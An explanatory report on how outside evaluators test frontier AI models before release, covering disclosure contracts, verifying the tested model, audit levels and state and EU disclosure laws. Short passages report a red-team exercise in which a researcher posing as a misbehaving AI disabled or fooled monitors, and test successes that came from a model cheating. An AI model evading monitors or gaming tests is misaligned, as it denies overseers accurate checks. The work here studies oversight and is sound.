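A few conditions could remain sensitive for longer. A statement that an evaluator tested an unreleased internal model would reveal that the model exists. Some numbers may also reveal more than outsiders expect. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI redacted figures about the length of transcripts and part of the name that one agent had given itself, citing intellectual property. In such cases, an evaluator could give a range or state that it had left something out. These cases don't justify withholding the number of days an evaluator spent testing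 a model that anyone can now use.

A contract could make this distinction in advance, as the Hugging Face agreement did by protecting METR's right to describe scope and terms while leaving OpenAI free to redact the evidence. A clause for ordinary pre-release tests could allow the evaluator, once the model is out, to publish the dates, the checkpoints, the type of access and whether there was any review. This would be more reliable than asking for approval afterwards, when a developer already knows whether the details are embarrassing.

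METR's terms are the best documented, and other evaluators may have different ones. OpenAI lists Apollo's report on o1 and a GPT-5 assessment by the security company Irregular among the publications it reviewed, so Apollo has worked under at least one similar restriction. Evaluators may also need permission to discuss their findings with each other. During its 2025 review, METR got permission to talk with Apollo about what Apollo had seen in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.

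OpenAI describes its work with CAISI and UK AISI separately from its third-party assessments, so its published excerpts may not apply to the government institutes. UK AISI has had at least some freedom to disclose its access, since it stated when it tested Claude Opus 4.5.

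## Does an attestation make a testing commitment verifiable?

An evaluator that is free to publish can still attest only to what it knows, such as when it tested a model and what it saw. It usually has to trust the developer about which model it tested. An attestation can therefore verify that testing took place under stated conditions, but it can't make a vague promise checkable. Even an accurate attestation may describe testing that was far too weak.

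### What an evaluator knows, and how

An evaluator knows first-hand the dates of its access, how many people tested the model and for how long, whether they worked through an API, what they asked for and what the developer refused. These facts are the most reliable part of an attestation because the evaluator has no good excuse for getting them wrong.

The evaluator can learn other facts only from the developer. For example, the text an API returns doesn't prove which checkpoint produced it. The evaluator also can't be certain that every safeguard was off. METR (2026) could see whether the "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol still refused requests, but a filter that weakened only a few answers would have been much harder to notice.

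An evaluator also normally learns from the developer whether stronger models exist. In May 2026, METR limited its updated review of Anthropic's February risk report to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and noted that the review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. METR could exclude Mythos Preview only because it knew the model existed. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, uses the term "portfolio blindness" for judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system while riskier ones run elsewhere. Employees may know about such systems when no evaluator does, which is one reason *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* calls for much stronger whistleblower protections.

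Some claims concern things an evaluator doesn't see, such as the work of other evaluators or the meeting where the company decided to release the model. The evaluator can state when it delivered its results. Results delivered after the decision can't have influenced it, but the company may have read earlier results closely or ignored them.

Most sentences in a system card mix these kinds of claim. Suppose Developer D, from the invented attestation for Model M, had written: "Before release, independent experts extensively tested Model M without safeguards, and their findings informed our decision." Evaluator E's attestation would show whether some of the claims in this sentence are true.

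| Part of D's claim | What E's attestation adds | Does it settle the point? |
|---|---|---|
| "Before release" | E's access ended on 27 March, and D released M on 7 April | Yes |
| "independent experts" | Three of E's staff did the work, with free access but no other payment and no job offers from D | Yes for E, but not for anyone else |
| "extensively" | 13 days of testing, with the cyber tests cut from ten runs per task to four | No, because the word has no agreed meaning |
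| "tested Model M" | E tested checkpoints it received on 2 and 18 March | No, because only D says how the released version differs |
| "without safeguards" | Classifiers off for capability tests; a helpful-only version of the older checkpoint | Partly, because E relies on D for what was off |
| "informed our decision" | Nothing | No |

The attestation is still useful where it doesn't settle whether a claim is true. A reader who learns that "extensively" meant 13 days can decide whether that was enough. The attestation can also disprove a claim more easily than it can prove one. If E's access had begun on 10 April, readers could tell from the attestation that "before release" was false, without seeing D's internal records.

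### METR's assurance checklist

METR's "assurance checklist" for GPT-5 covered assumptions that testing alone couldn't establish. METR's results depended partly on how OpenAI had trained the model. If the training had penalised suspicious thoughts, for example, a clean chain of thought would be weak evidence of good behaviour.

OpenAI's answers reassured METR, which nevertheless warned that it would take considerable work to extend this approach as models became more capable.

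How much a company's assurance should reassure an evaluator depends on how likely the company would be to admit a problem. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that training put pressure on the model's reasoning. If a company with this problem would admit it half the time, a reassuring answer lowers the estimate to about 5%. If the company would never admit the problem, or doesn't know about it, the estimate stays at 10%. A company could realistically be unaware of the problem, since Anthropic had to correct its own answer on this subject in 2025 after METR asked for details.

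An attestation that relies on such answers should mark them. "The developer told us that it did not train against the chain of thought" and "we saw no sign of training against the chain of thought" are different claims, and a reader can't tell them apart once an evaluator has merged them into "the model's reasoning was reliable".

METR has since found ways to rely less on assurances. For its Frontier Risk Report, companies stated that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. According to its *Progress Report March - June 2026*, METR also tested models on four benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning, and ran experiments on how misleading written reasoning can be. It found that the most advanced models at the time relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. If a model has to write out a difficult plan, a monitor has a chance to catch it,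 but the finding doesn't prove that the companies' statements about training were true.

In the same project, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR could then describe from experience how well the monitors worked instead of repeating Anthropic's account. Deeper access produces more findings and also lets evaluators verify some of a developer's assurances for themselves.

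### ARC Prize and the two versions of o3

Assurances about training are hard for readers to check, but a change of model can show up in public scores, as it did with OpenAI's o3. ARC Prize, a nonprofit unconnected with the ARC that tested GPT-4, runs a set of reasoning puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI models. OpenAI invited it to present results for o3 in December 2024, four months before the model's release. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported a score of 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

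When OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, ARC Prize added a dated notice to its old post that OpenAI had confirmed the released version was not the one ARC Prize had tested. Six days later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explained the differences. The public o3 was a different model that could process images, and OpenAI had fine-tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI indicated that the public version could not use as much computing while answering as the preview could. It also disclosed that it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The public model was not trained directly on the puzzles.

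The public o3 scored 41% on the same test at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. ARC Prize also tried the high setting, which was probably the closest match to the December tests, but the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the tasks that came back first tended to be easier.

ARC Prize's original post accurately described the model it had tested, but the name "o3" later came to refer to a different one. ARC Prize would have known from the fall in scores that something had changed even if OpenAI had said nothing, but it couldn't have identified the cause. A different model, less computing and less exposure to the puzzles could each lower a score, and ARC Prize needed OpenAI to tell it that all three applied.

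In this case the tested model outperformed the one available to the public. That is the less dangerous mistake in safety testing, because the test overstates what the public model can do. It is worse to test an early version with faults that the developer later fixes, as the US and UK institutes may have done with o1.

ARC Prize's dated notice is a good example for evaluators who test before a release. METR made a similar promise when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. It named the two drafts it had read, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026, and promised to publish an updated review if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions. METR could check for such changes by reading the public report, but an evaluator can't check a closed model for changes by reading it.

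### Proving which model an evaluator tested

The simplest link between a tested model and a released one is a version identifier, such as a dated snapshot name. The evaluator includes the name it used in its attestation, and readers check whether the developer sells a model under that name. This would prevent innocent confusion, like METR's use of "GPT-5" for gpt-5-thinking. It offers little protection against a dishonest developer, because the developer assigns the names and decides which weights each name refers to.

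A model's name also identifies only part of what the evaluator tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines a "configuration" as the exact system tested and the evaluation conditions. OpenAI wants evaluators to report the reasoning setting, the tools, the safeguards and the harness, which is the software that lets a model carry out a task. These details can change a result considerably. For instance, GPT-5.5 does better in long simulated cyberattacks when the harness condenses earlier work so that the model can keep track of it. Two evaluators could therefore test identical weights and reach different conclusions about how dangerous the model is. A developer can also change the system prompt or loosen a filter after the test without changing the weights.

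A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file, can identify a model's exact weights. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string, so two files with the same hash are practically certain to be identical. This works well for models whose weights anyone can download. METR has tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without any company's involvement, and an evaluator in that position can publish the hash of the exact file it ran.

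For a closed model, the evaluator doesn't have the model file, so the developer would have to supply the hash, which makes it another developer assurance. The hash would still commit the developer to one version, so a court or an auditor who later obtained the file could detect a switch. But a hash shows only whether two files are the same, not how much they differ. It would change just as completely if the developer compressed the model to make it cheaper to run, with almost no change in behavior, as it would if the developer trained the model to write better malware.

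An evaluator can also repeat its tests on the public model after release, as ARC Prize did. This needs no special access, and the developer's NDA need not cover the new results. The main weakness is statistical noise. Suppose a model answers 60% of 200 questions correctly before release, and the evaluator gives the public version a fresh set of 200. Chance alone could produce a gap of almost ten percentage points between two identical models. With 2,000 questions in each set, that gap falls to about three points. Reusing the same questions would narrow it further, as would comparing log-probabilities where the developer provides them.

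Even a perfect match shows only that the two versions behave alike on those questions. The evaluator also can't repeat its most important tests if those tests used a helpful-only model, which the public never receives. For ordinary capability tests, though, a rerun is probably the best check available today, because it doesn't require trusting the developer.

Verified computation would go further by proving which weights produced an answer. In one approach, a chip signs a record of the software and model it is running, using a key that the chip's owner can't extract. In another, the developer supplies a mathematical proof that an answer came from weights with a particular hash, without revealing the weights. An evaluator could then publish the hash as verified.

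Both approaches are far from ready for routine use by evaluators. Producing a mathematical proof takes far more computing than producing the answer it verifies. The signed records can be trusted only if the chip's manufacturer can be trusted and nobody has tampered with the hardware. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried mutually protected evaluations on specialised Nvidia hardware, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. A proof also covers only the server that the evaluator used, so to show that the public is getting the same model, the developer would have to provide proofs for the public servers too.

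### Reading silence as bad news

Readers might also learn something when an evaluator publishes no attestation. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, explained why a seller's silence about quality can suggest that the quality is low. They assumed that the seller knows the quality of its product, can prove it at no cost and can't lie about it, and that buyers know all this. Under those conditions, every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose its quality.

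To apply this argument to testing time, suppose that developers gave their evaluators 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 working days, with equal numbers of developers in each group. If none disclosed the time they gave, readers would assume the average, 10 days. Developers that gave 15 or 20 days would gain by disclosing, so they would do so. The average for the silent developers would then be 5 days, and those that gave 10 would disclose. That would lower the average to 2.5 days, and those that gave 5 would disclose too. Readers would then know that the developers still silent had given no time.

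Outside testing of AI models doesn't meet these conditions. Evaluators can have innocent reasons for silence, such as NDAs or their own confidentiality rules. METR's policy, for example, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and covers its relationships with AI companies as well as its access to unreleased models. In the example, suppose half the developers in each group stay silent for reasons unrelated to testing time. Readers can't tell which silent developers gave little time, so their best guess for any of them is about 8 days. A developer that gave 5 days therefore looks better if it says nothing.

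A developer can usually waive its own NDA, so the NDA is a weaker excuse for the developer's silence than for the evaluator's. But if both are silent, readers can't tell from that alone whether the developer refused permission, the evaluator never asked for it, or the evaluator prefers not to discuss any of its clients.

When evaluators are unnamed, readers cannot notice that one has failed to publish its dates, because they don't know it took part. Google's testers for Gemini 3 Pro were unnamed, so no particular organisation's failure to publish dates could count against Google.

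Readers can also infer less from a developer's silence when reporting is optional. Frontier Model Forum (2025), the main industry body for developers of advanced models, outlined how its members carry out third-party assessments "where appropriate". A developer with no outside testing can argue that it wasn't appropriate this time, and readers who never expected a disclosure have no reason to notice its absence. Inferring anything from silence also requires attentive readers, and even professional commentators sometimes overlook a plain statement in a system card.

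Developers could, with little effort, make silence much more informative by naming every outside evaluator and letting each one publish the basic conditions after release. If a developer named five organisations and four published their dates, readers could reasonably ask what happened with the fifth.

### What financial auditors have that evaluators lack

The economists assume that developers don't lie, but real developers can, and their staff can be honestly mistaken. Financial auditors have long dealt with both problems. Their closest equivalent to METR's checklist is the management representation letter, in which a company's senior managers confirm in writing that, among other things, they have given the auditor all the relevant records and disclosed any fraud they know of. Auditors must still check the accounts themselves, and if managers refuse to sign the letter, the auditor may decline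 to give an opinion. AI evaluators often have only the developer's assurances. OpenAI assured METR that its internal results were consistent with METR's, but METR couldn't inspect them.

False statements to auditors also carry penalties. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 allows up to ten years in prison for executives who knowingly certify a false financial report, and up to twenty if they do so wilfully. It also prohibits officers and directors from misleading their company's auditors. If OpenAI had answered METR's checklist falsely in 2025, the most likely consequence would probably have been that METR found out and published the fact, but METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

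Under the international standard ISA 705 and the American standard AS 3105, an auditor that reports a serious scope limitation must also qualify its opinion or, in the worst cases, decline to give one. Apollo did something similar when it gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, although no one has claimed that Anthropic withheld evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites both standards in proposing that AI auditors "make adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification. That is harsher than what accountants do, since an auditor who can't see the inventory records reports this but doesn't conclude that there is no inventory.

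An accountant's qualified opinion puts pressure on a company because investors and lenders notice it, and a listed company can't go without an audit. But an AI developer that dislikes an evaluator's scope limitation can choose another evaluator for its next model, or none. Until that changes, a scope limitation in an attestation will inform readers without putting much pressure on the developer.

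Audits also fail. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. They also describe an "expectations gap" between the public, which thinks an audit rules out fraud, and auditors, who promise less. A similar gap appeared in AI when readers mistook METR's early research for an audit, which METR had to correct in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. This would be easy to adopt in attestations, where a named person at the evaluator could sign the statement about its access.

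### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions about a company. The auditor relies heavily on what the company says at the lower levels, but gathers enough evidence of its own at the higher levels to detect deliberate deception.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor does beyond describing its access | What it still can't rule out |
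|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Runs its own tests on several checkpoints, reads company documents, interviews key staff | Undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Repeats some of the company's internal tests, examines release decisions, checks that the audited and deployed models match | Sophisticated fraud, problems in areas it didn't sample |
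| AAL-3, high | Several years | Examines the internals of all models, tracks the company's use of computing, can investigate any decision | Tampered monitoring systems, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Verifies the hardware, makes surprise inspections, has several independent teams repeat the work | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Most of the pre-release tests that evaluators have described so far would reach AAL-1 at best. In the proposal's example of an AAL-1 conclusion, the auditor reports that it found no evidence, in a three-week evaluation using API access, that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is much like an attestation with a finding added. At AAL-2, the auditor might instead report that it had reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. An evaluator with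 only API access can't report this, however candid it is about its access.

Training a large model takes a great deal of computing, so an auditor who can account for all of a company's chips has a chance of noticing an undisclosed training run. Even a long, detailed attestation from an outside tester can't offer that chance.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, would cost several million dollars a year and weren't feasible when they wrote. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if significant investment began soon.

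They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the co-authors work at METR, so this isn't an independent judgement, though the review's reliance on Anthropic's answers fits the description of AAL-1. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic in autumn 2026 looks closer to AAL-2 because of its length and the depth of its access, but it covered one question rather than the company's safety practices as a whole.

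An audit conclusion can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the model version and safety settings it depends on, and to expire when these change materially. An attestation that E tested a checkpoint in March stays true, but it becomes less relevant each time D updates the model.

### Vague promises and weak tests

No level of assurance can verify a promise without definite content, such as one to involve outside experts "where appropriate". A checkable promise would be more like "Before each major release, we will give at least one named outside organisation 20 business days with the final checkpoint, with safeguards off, and let it publish the dates." An evaluator could confirm from its own knowledge its name, the length of its access and its freedom to publish the dates. Unless it had one of the technical checks, it would have to take the developer's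 word that the checkpoint was final and the safeguards were off.

A developer could keep even this promise and the testing could still be poor. OpenAI cites a UK AISI evaluation of simulated cyberattacks in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound on what the model can do. An evaluator that stopped at 10 million tokens could have reported its budget, dates and checkpoint accurately, and its result would still have understated the danger.

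OpenAI's list of what evaluators should report includes the budget, the harness and the checks for cheating, all of which help readers judge whether a test was adequate. It doesn't include the dates of access or the developer's control over publication, which readers also need to know.

Judging adequacy also takes expertise that most readers don't have. Anthropic gave METR (2026) additional non-public material for the review of its February risk report, but METR still found weaknesses in the argument.

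METR's work on GPT-5.4 shows how much a result can depend on analysis that an access statement doesn't cover. The model at first appeared to have a time horizon of roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and found that some of the successes came from cheating. METR had the same access to the model for both estimates.

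## What do laws and codes already require to be disclosed?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a summary of outside testing, and New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice calls for much more detail, but most of it goes to a regulator rather than the public.

### When the EU Code requires outside testing

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet those duties. Providers may also show compliance by other appropriate methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A developer that hasn't signed the Code must therefore satisfy the Act, but doesn't have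 to follow the Code's details.

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must, with two exceptions, have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests.

Under the Code, a developer can skip outside testing for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially raise it. Google made a similar judgement when it relied on tests of an earlier Gemini 3 Pro. The Code also lets the developer make the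 comparison itself, but the developer must justify the result to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

A developer can also go without outside testing if it searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can do this work, so the exception could matter in practice.

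The AI Office is still deciding which evaluators count as qualified. In July 2026 it presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes the resulting views as subject to change.

Evaluators should receive "adequate" access, information, time and other resources. Appendix 3.4 lists what this can include, where appropriate, such as activations, gradients, the chain of thought, a helpful-only version, the system prompt and past test results. It gives the 20-business-day benchmark only as an example of adequate time. Developers need an evaluator's express permission to store or analyse its prompts and results.

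### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model. They must either describe in it the access and other resources they gave outside evaluators, or have the evaluators send this information directly to the AI Office at the same time. The second option is the closest thing in these legal texts to an access attestation, because the evaluator describes its own access. But only the AI Office receives that description, and the developer chooses whether to use this option.

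The developer must also explain in the report whether and how the evaluators' input informed the decision to release the model, which an access attestation can't show. It must explain why it chose its evaluators, or justify having none, and include any reports they have written, as far as confidentiality obligations allow.

The developer can't redact the Model Report unless national security law requires it, but may deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The interim report it provides until then must cover the reasons for releasing the model and any material changes in the wider risks, but doesn't have to describe the evaluators' access. About three weeks could therefore pass after the model's release before the AI Office learns that a test lasted four days.

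The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and of the safety and security measures, but it need not name the evaluators or describe their access. A developer could therefore comply while disclosing the dates, checkpoints and safeguard settings for every outside test only to the AI Office.

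Evaluators have stronger protection once a model is on the market. Signatories must then give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version, its chain of thought, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer". This access would let an evaluator repeat its helpful-only tests after release.

Developers may not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing their findings if the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. A developer can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. A sensible reading of the Code's term "findings" would include the dates and conditions of the tests.

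The Code itself sets no fines, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million under the Act (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The grounds include giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A developer that exaggerated its outside testing in such a reply would risk a fine. The consequences of exaggerating only in a public summary are less clear.

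### The Commission's own evaluations

The European Commission can also test a model itself under *Article 92* of the Act. It may do so when the information it has gathered isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel.

The rules on its access were still a draft in April 2026, when the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed their broad scope and recommended seven improvements. The Commission adopted them on 20 July as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), and they entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

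The Commission can demand far more than outside evaluators usually get, including the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure, and everything the developer's employees can use. It can also make the developer switch off logging, which protects private test questions. Each decision to demand access must set a deadline for providing it, but the regulation sets no minimum testing time.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. It doesn't have to reject an expert who had one. A stricter rule would probably exclude many established evaluators, because organizations such as METR routinely sign NDAs with developers.

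The experts must protect business secrets and other confidential information, and the EU treaty's duty of professional secrecy applies to them. The regulation gives them no right to publish an account of their access. They could have the deepest access of any outside testers yet be among the least free to describe it. The Commission can act on what they find, but readers can't compare a system card with the experts' experience until the Commission publishes something.

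### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and must publish a report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. According to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, the report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The developer can include this information in its system card.

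"Extent" suggests that a bare yes or no isn't enough, but the law doesn't define the word. A developer doesn't have to name its evaluators or state how long they had to test, which checkpoint they tested or whether the safeguards were on. Google published its paragraph on Gemini 3 Pro before the law took effect, but a similar paragraph would probably comply today. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the law is binding, but it is hardly more specific about what to disclose.

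SB 53 is stronger on false statements. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, which must describe how they use third parties to assess risk. If a developer wrote in a system card that an evaluator had a month for testing when it had four days, a court could well treat that as a materially false statement about managing risk. A vague phrase like "extensive testing" would be much harder to challenge.

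The ban doesn't apply to statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception would almost certainly protect a company that wrote "15 days" where its evaluator wrote "three weeks". Legislators added it before the bill passed and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The enacted maximum is $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, and only from large developers, even though the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller ones.

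The attorney general would first have to find out that a statement was false. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that, without a robust requirement for third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. An evaluator's dated statement could provide the missing evidence about outside testing. According to another California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits.

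SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only a developer's employees, and the main new ones are for staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. Those staff may report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The protections don't cover an outside evaluator's staff, so an NDA could still stop them from correcting a developer's account.

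### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a model. The requirement has the same wording as California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' transparency reports identical.

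A developer can therefore publish one vague sentence and use it in both California and New York. New York's attorney general enforces the Act, and private parties can't sue under it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The Act has no whistleblower provisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so a developer's staff have less protection in New York than in California.

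### Illinois's SB 315 and its audits

Illinois uses the same wording about third-party evaluators, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Unlike the other two states, it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later.

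The auditor must be competent in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But the auditor is checking compliance and might not test a model at all. The published summaries of the law mention no minimum testing time and no access to a helpful-only version of the model or to its chain of thought.

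The audit could still help verify claims about outside testing. An auditor who can read a developer's contracts and emails could establish when an evaluator received a model and whether the developer refused any of its requests. Whether the auditor would check depends on the scope of the audit, which lawyers describe differently. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) refers more broadly to the developer's obligations under the Act. DLA Piper's quotation is better evidence than Skadden's paraphrase, and if the scope is that narrow, an auditor might never check what a system card says about METR or Apollo.

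The auditor's report must describe the audit's method, any conflicts of interest and any material deviations from the law. The lead auditor must sign it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, much as Brundage and colleagues recommended. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer, not the auditor, publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency. An auditor that disagreed with the summary would have to rely on the redacted copy to make the disagreement clear.

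### Where federal law could intervene

Congress could override state rules like these, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. For instance, if CAISI's agreement with a developer required secrecy about a test, the developer might not have to mention CAISI's involvement in its California report.

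Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to using SB 53 as the federal standard over how developers' claims are verified. A federal law could address this objection by requiring audits and still leave evaluators unable to publish anything themselves.

### The evaluator's right to publish

| Instrument | Who must disclose, and to whom | Access conditions covered | Does the evaluator speak for itself? | Who can act on a false statement |
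|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Model Report | Signatories, to the AI Office | Access and other resources given to evaluators | Only if the developer has it report directly to the AI Office | The Commission, through fines under the AI Act |
| EU Code, public summary | Signatories, to the public, where necessary | None required | No | Less clear |
| EU Code, testing after release | Evaluators may publish findings | No list | Yes, after a delay of up to 30 business days in normal cases | No specific rule |
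| EU Regulation 2026/1755 | Developers give access to the Commission | Set by the Commission in each decision | No right to publish | The Commission |
| California SB 53 | Large developers, to the public | "Extent" of evaluators' involvement | No | The attorney general, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers, to the public | "Extent" of evaluators' involvement | No | The attorney general |
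| Illinois SB 315, reports from 2027 | Large developers, to the public | "Extent" of evaluators' involvement | No | The attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Large developers, to the public and a state agency | Method of the audit; no list of model access | The auditor writes and signs, but the developer redacts and publishes | The attorney general |

The three state laws require developers to describe outside testing but do not give evaluators a right to describe it themselves. Under a contract like the one OpenAI published, an evaluator would still need permission to correct a misleading system card.

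The gap is smaller in the EU, but it still exists. The Code's rules on Model Reports refer to evaluators keeping "control over the publication of their findings". In context, the phrase limits which reports a developer must pass to the AI Office, and it appears beside a requirement to respect existing confidentiality obligations. It may stop a developer from circulating an evaluator's report against the evaluator's wishes, but it doesn't free the evaluator to publish findings covered by an NDA.

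The Code's definition of independence might help a little more. An independent evaluator must be free from the developer's control "in reaching conclusions", including through safeguards in its contract. A developer's power to veto those conclusions would be hard to reconcile with this definition. But an evaluator can reach its conclusions freely, send them to the developer and still be unable to publish them.

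Legislators could close most of the gap in disclosure rules without requiring more testing. SB 53 already bars contracts that stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers to the attorney general. A similar clause could bar contracts that stop an evaluator from describing its access to a model once the model is public.

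## How has disclosure been used as a demand on AI companies?

Campaigners asked AI companies to publish details of their outside testing before any law required it. In the best-documented case, 63 British politicians asked Google in 2025 to name the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro and give the exact dates of their work.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro campaign

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, free for anyone to use, and published nothing about safety tests at the time. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that Google had already run the tests. Doshi said experimental releases were a limited way to collect feedback, and that a model card (Google's name for a short system card) would follow with the production version. By then, according to TIME, every one of Google's free users, who number in the hundreds of millions,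 could already use the model.

Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported on 9 April, in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that critics saw the missing report as a breach of Google's public promises. Google would not tell Nolan and Kahn whether UK AISI had tested the model. Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. PauseAI's timeline, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, notes that this first card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a longer document that mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. It also told Fortune that it would publish fuller safety reports "once per model family".

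PauseAI is a campaign group whose ultimate goal is a moratorium on developing the most advanced AI. On 30 June it held its biggest protest up to that time, outside Google DeepMind's London office, but what it asked for there was much more modest. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) lists three demands:

1. Google should count a model as deployed once the public can use it.
2. Google should publish a timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models.
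3. For each release, Google should name the government bodies and outside organisations that test the model, and give "the exact timelines" of their work.

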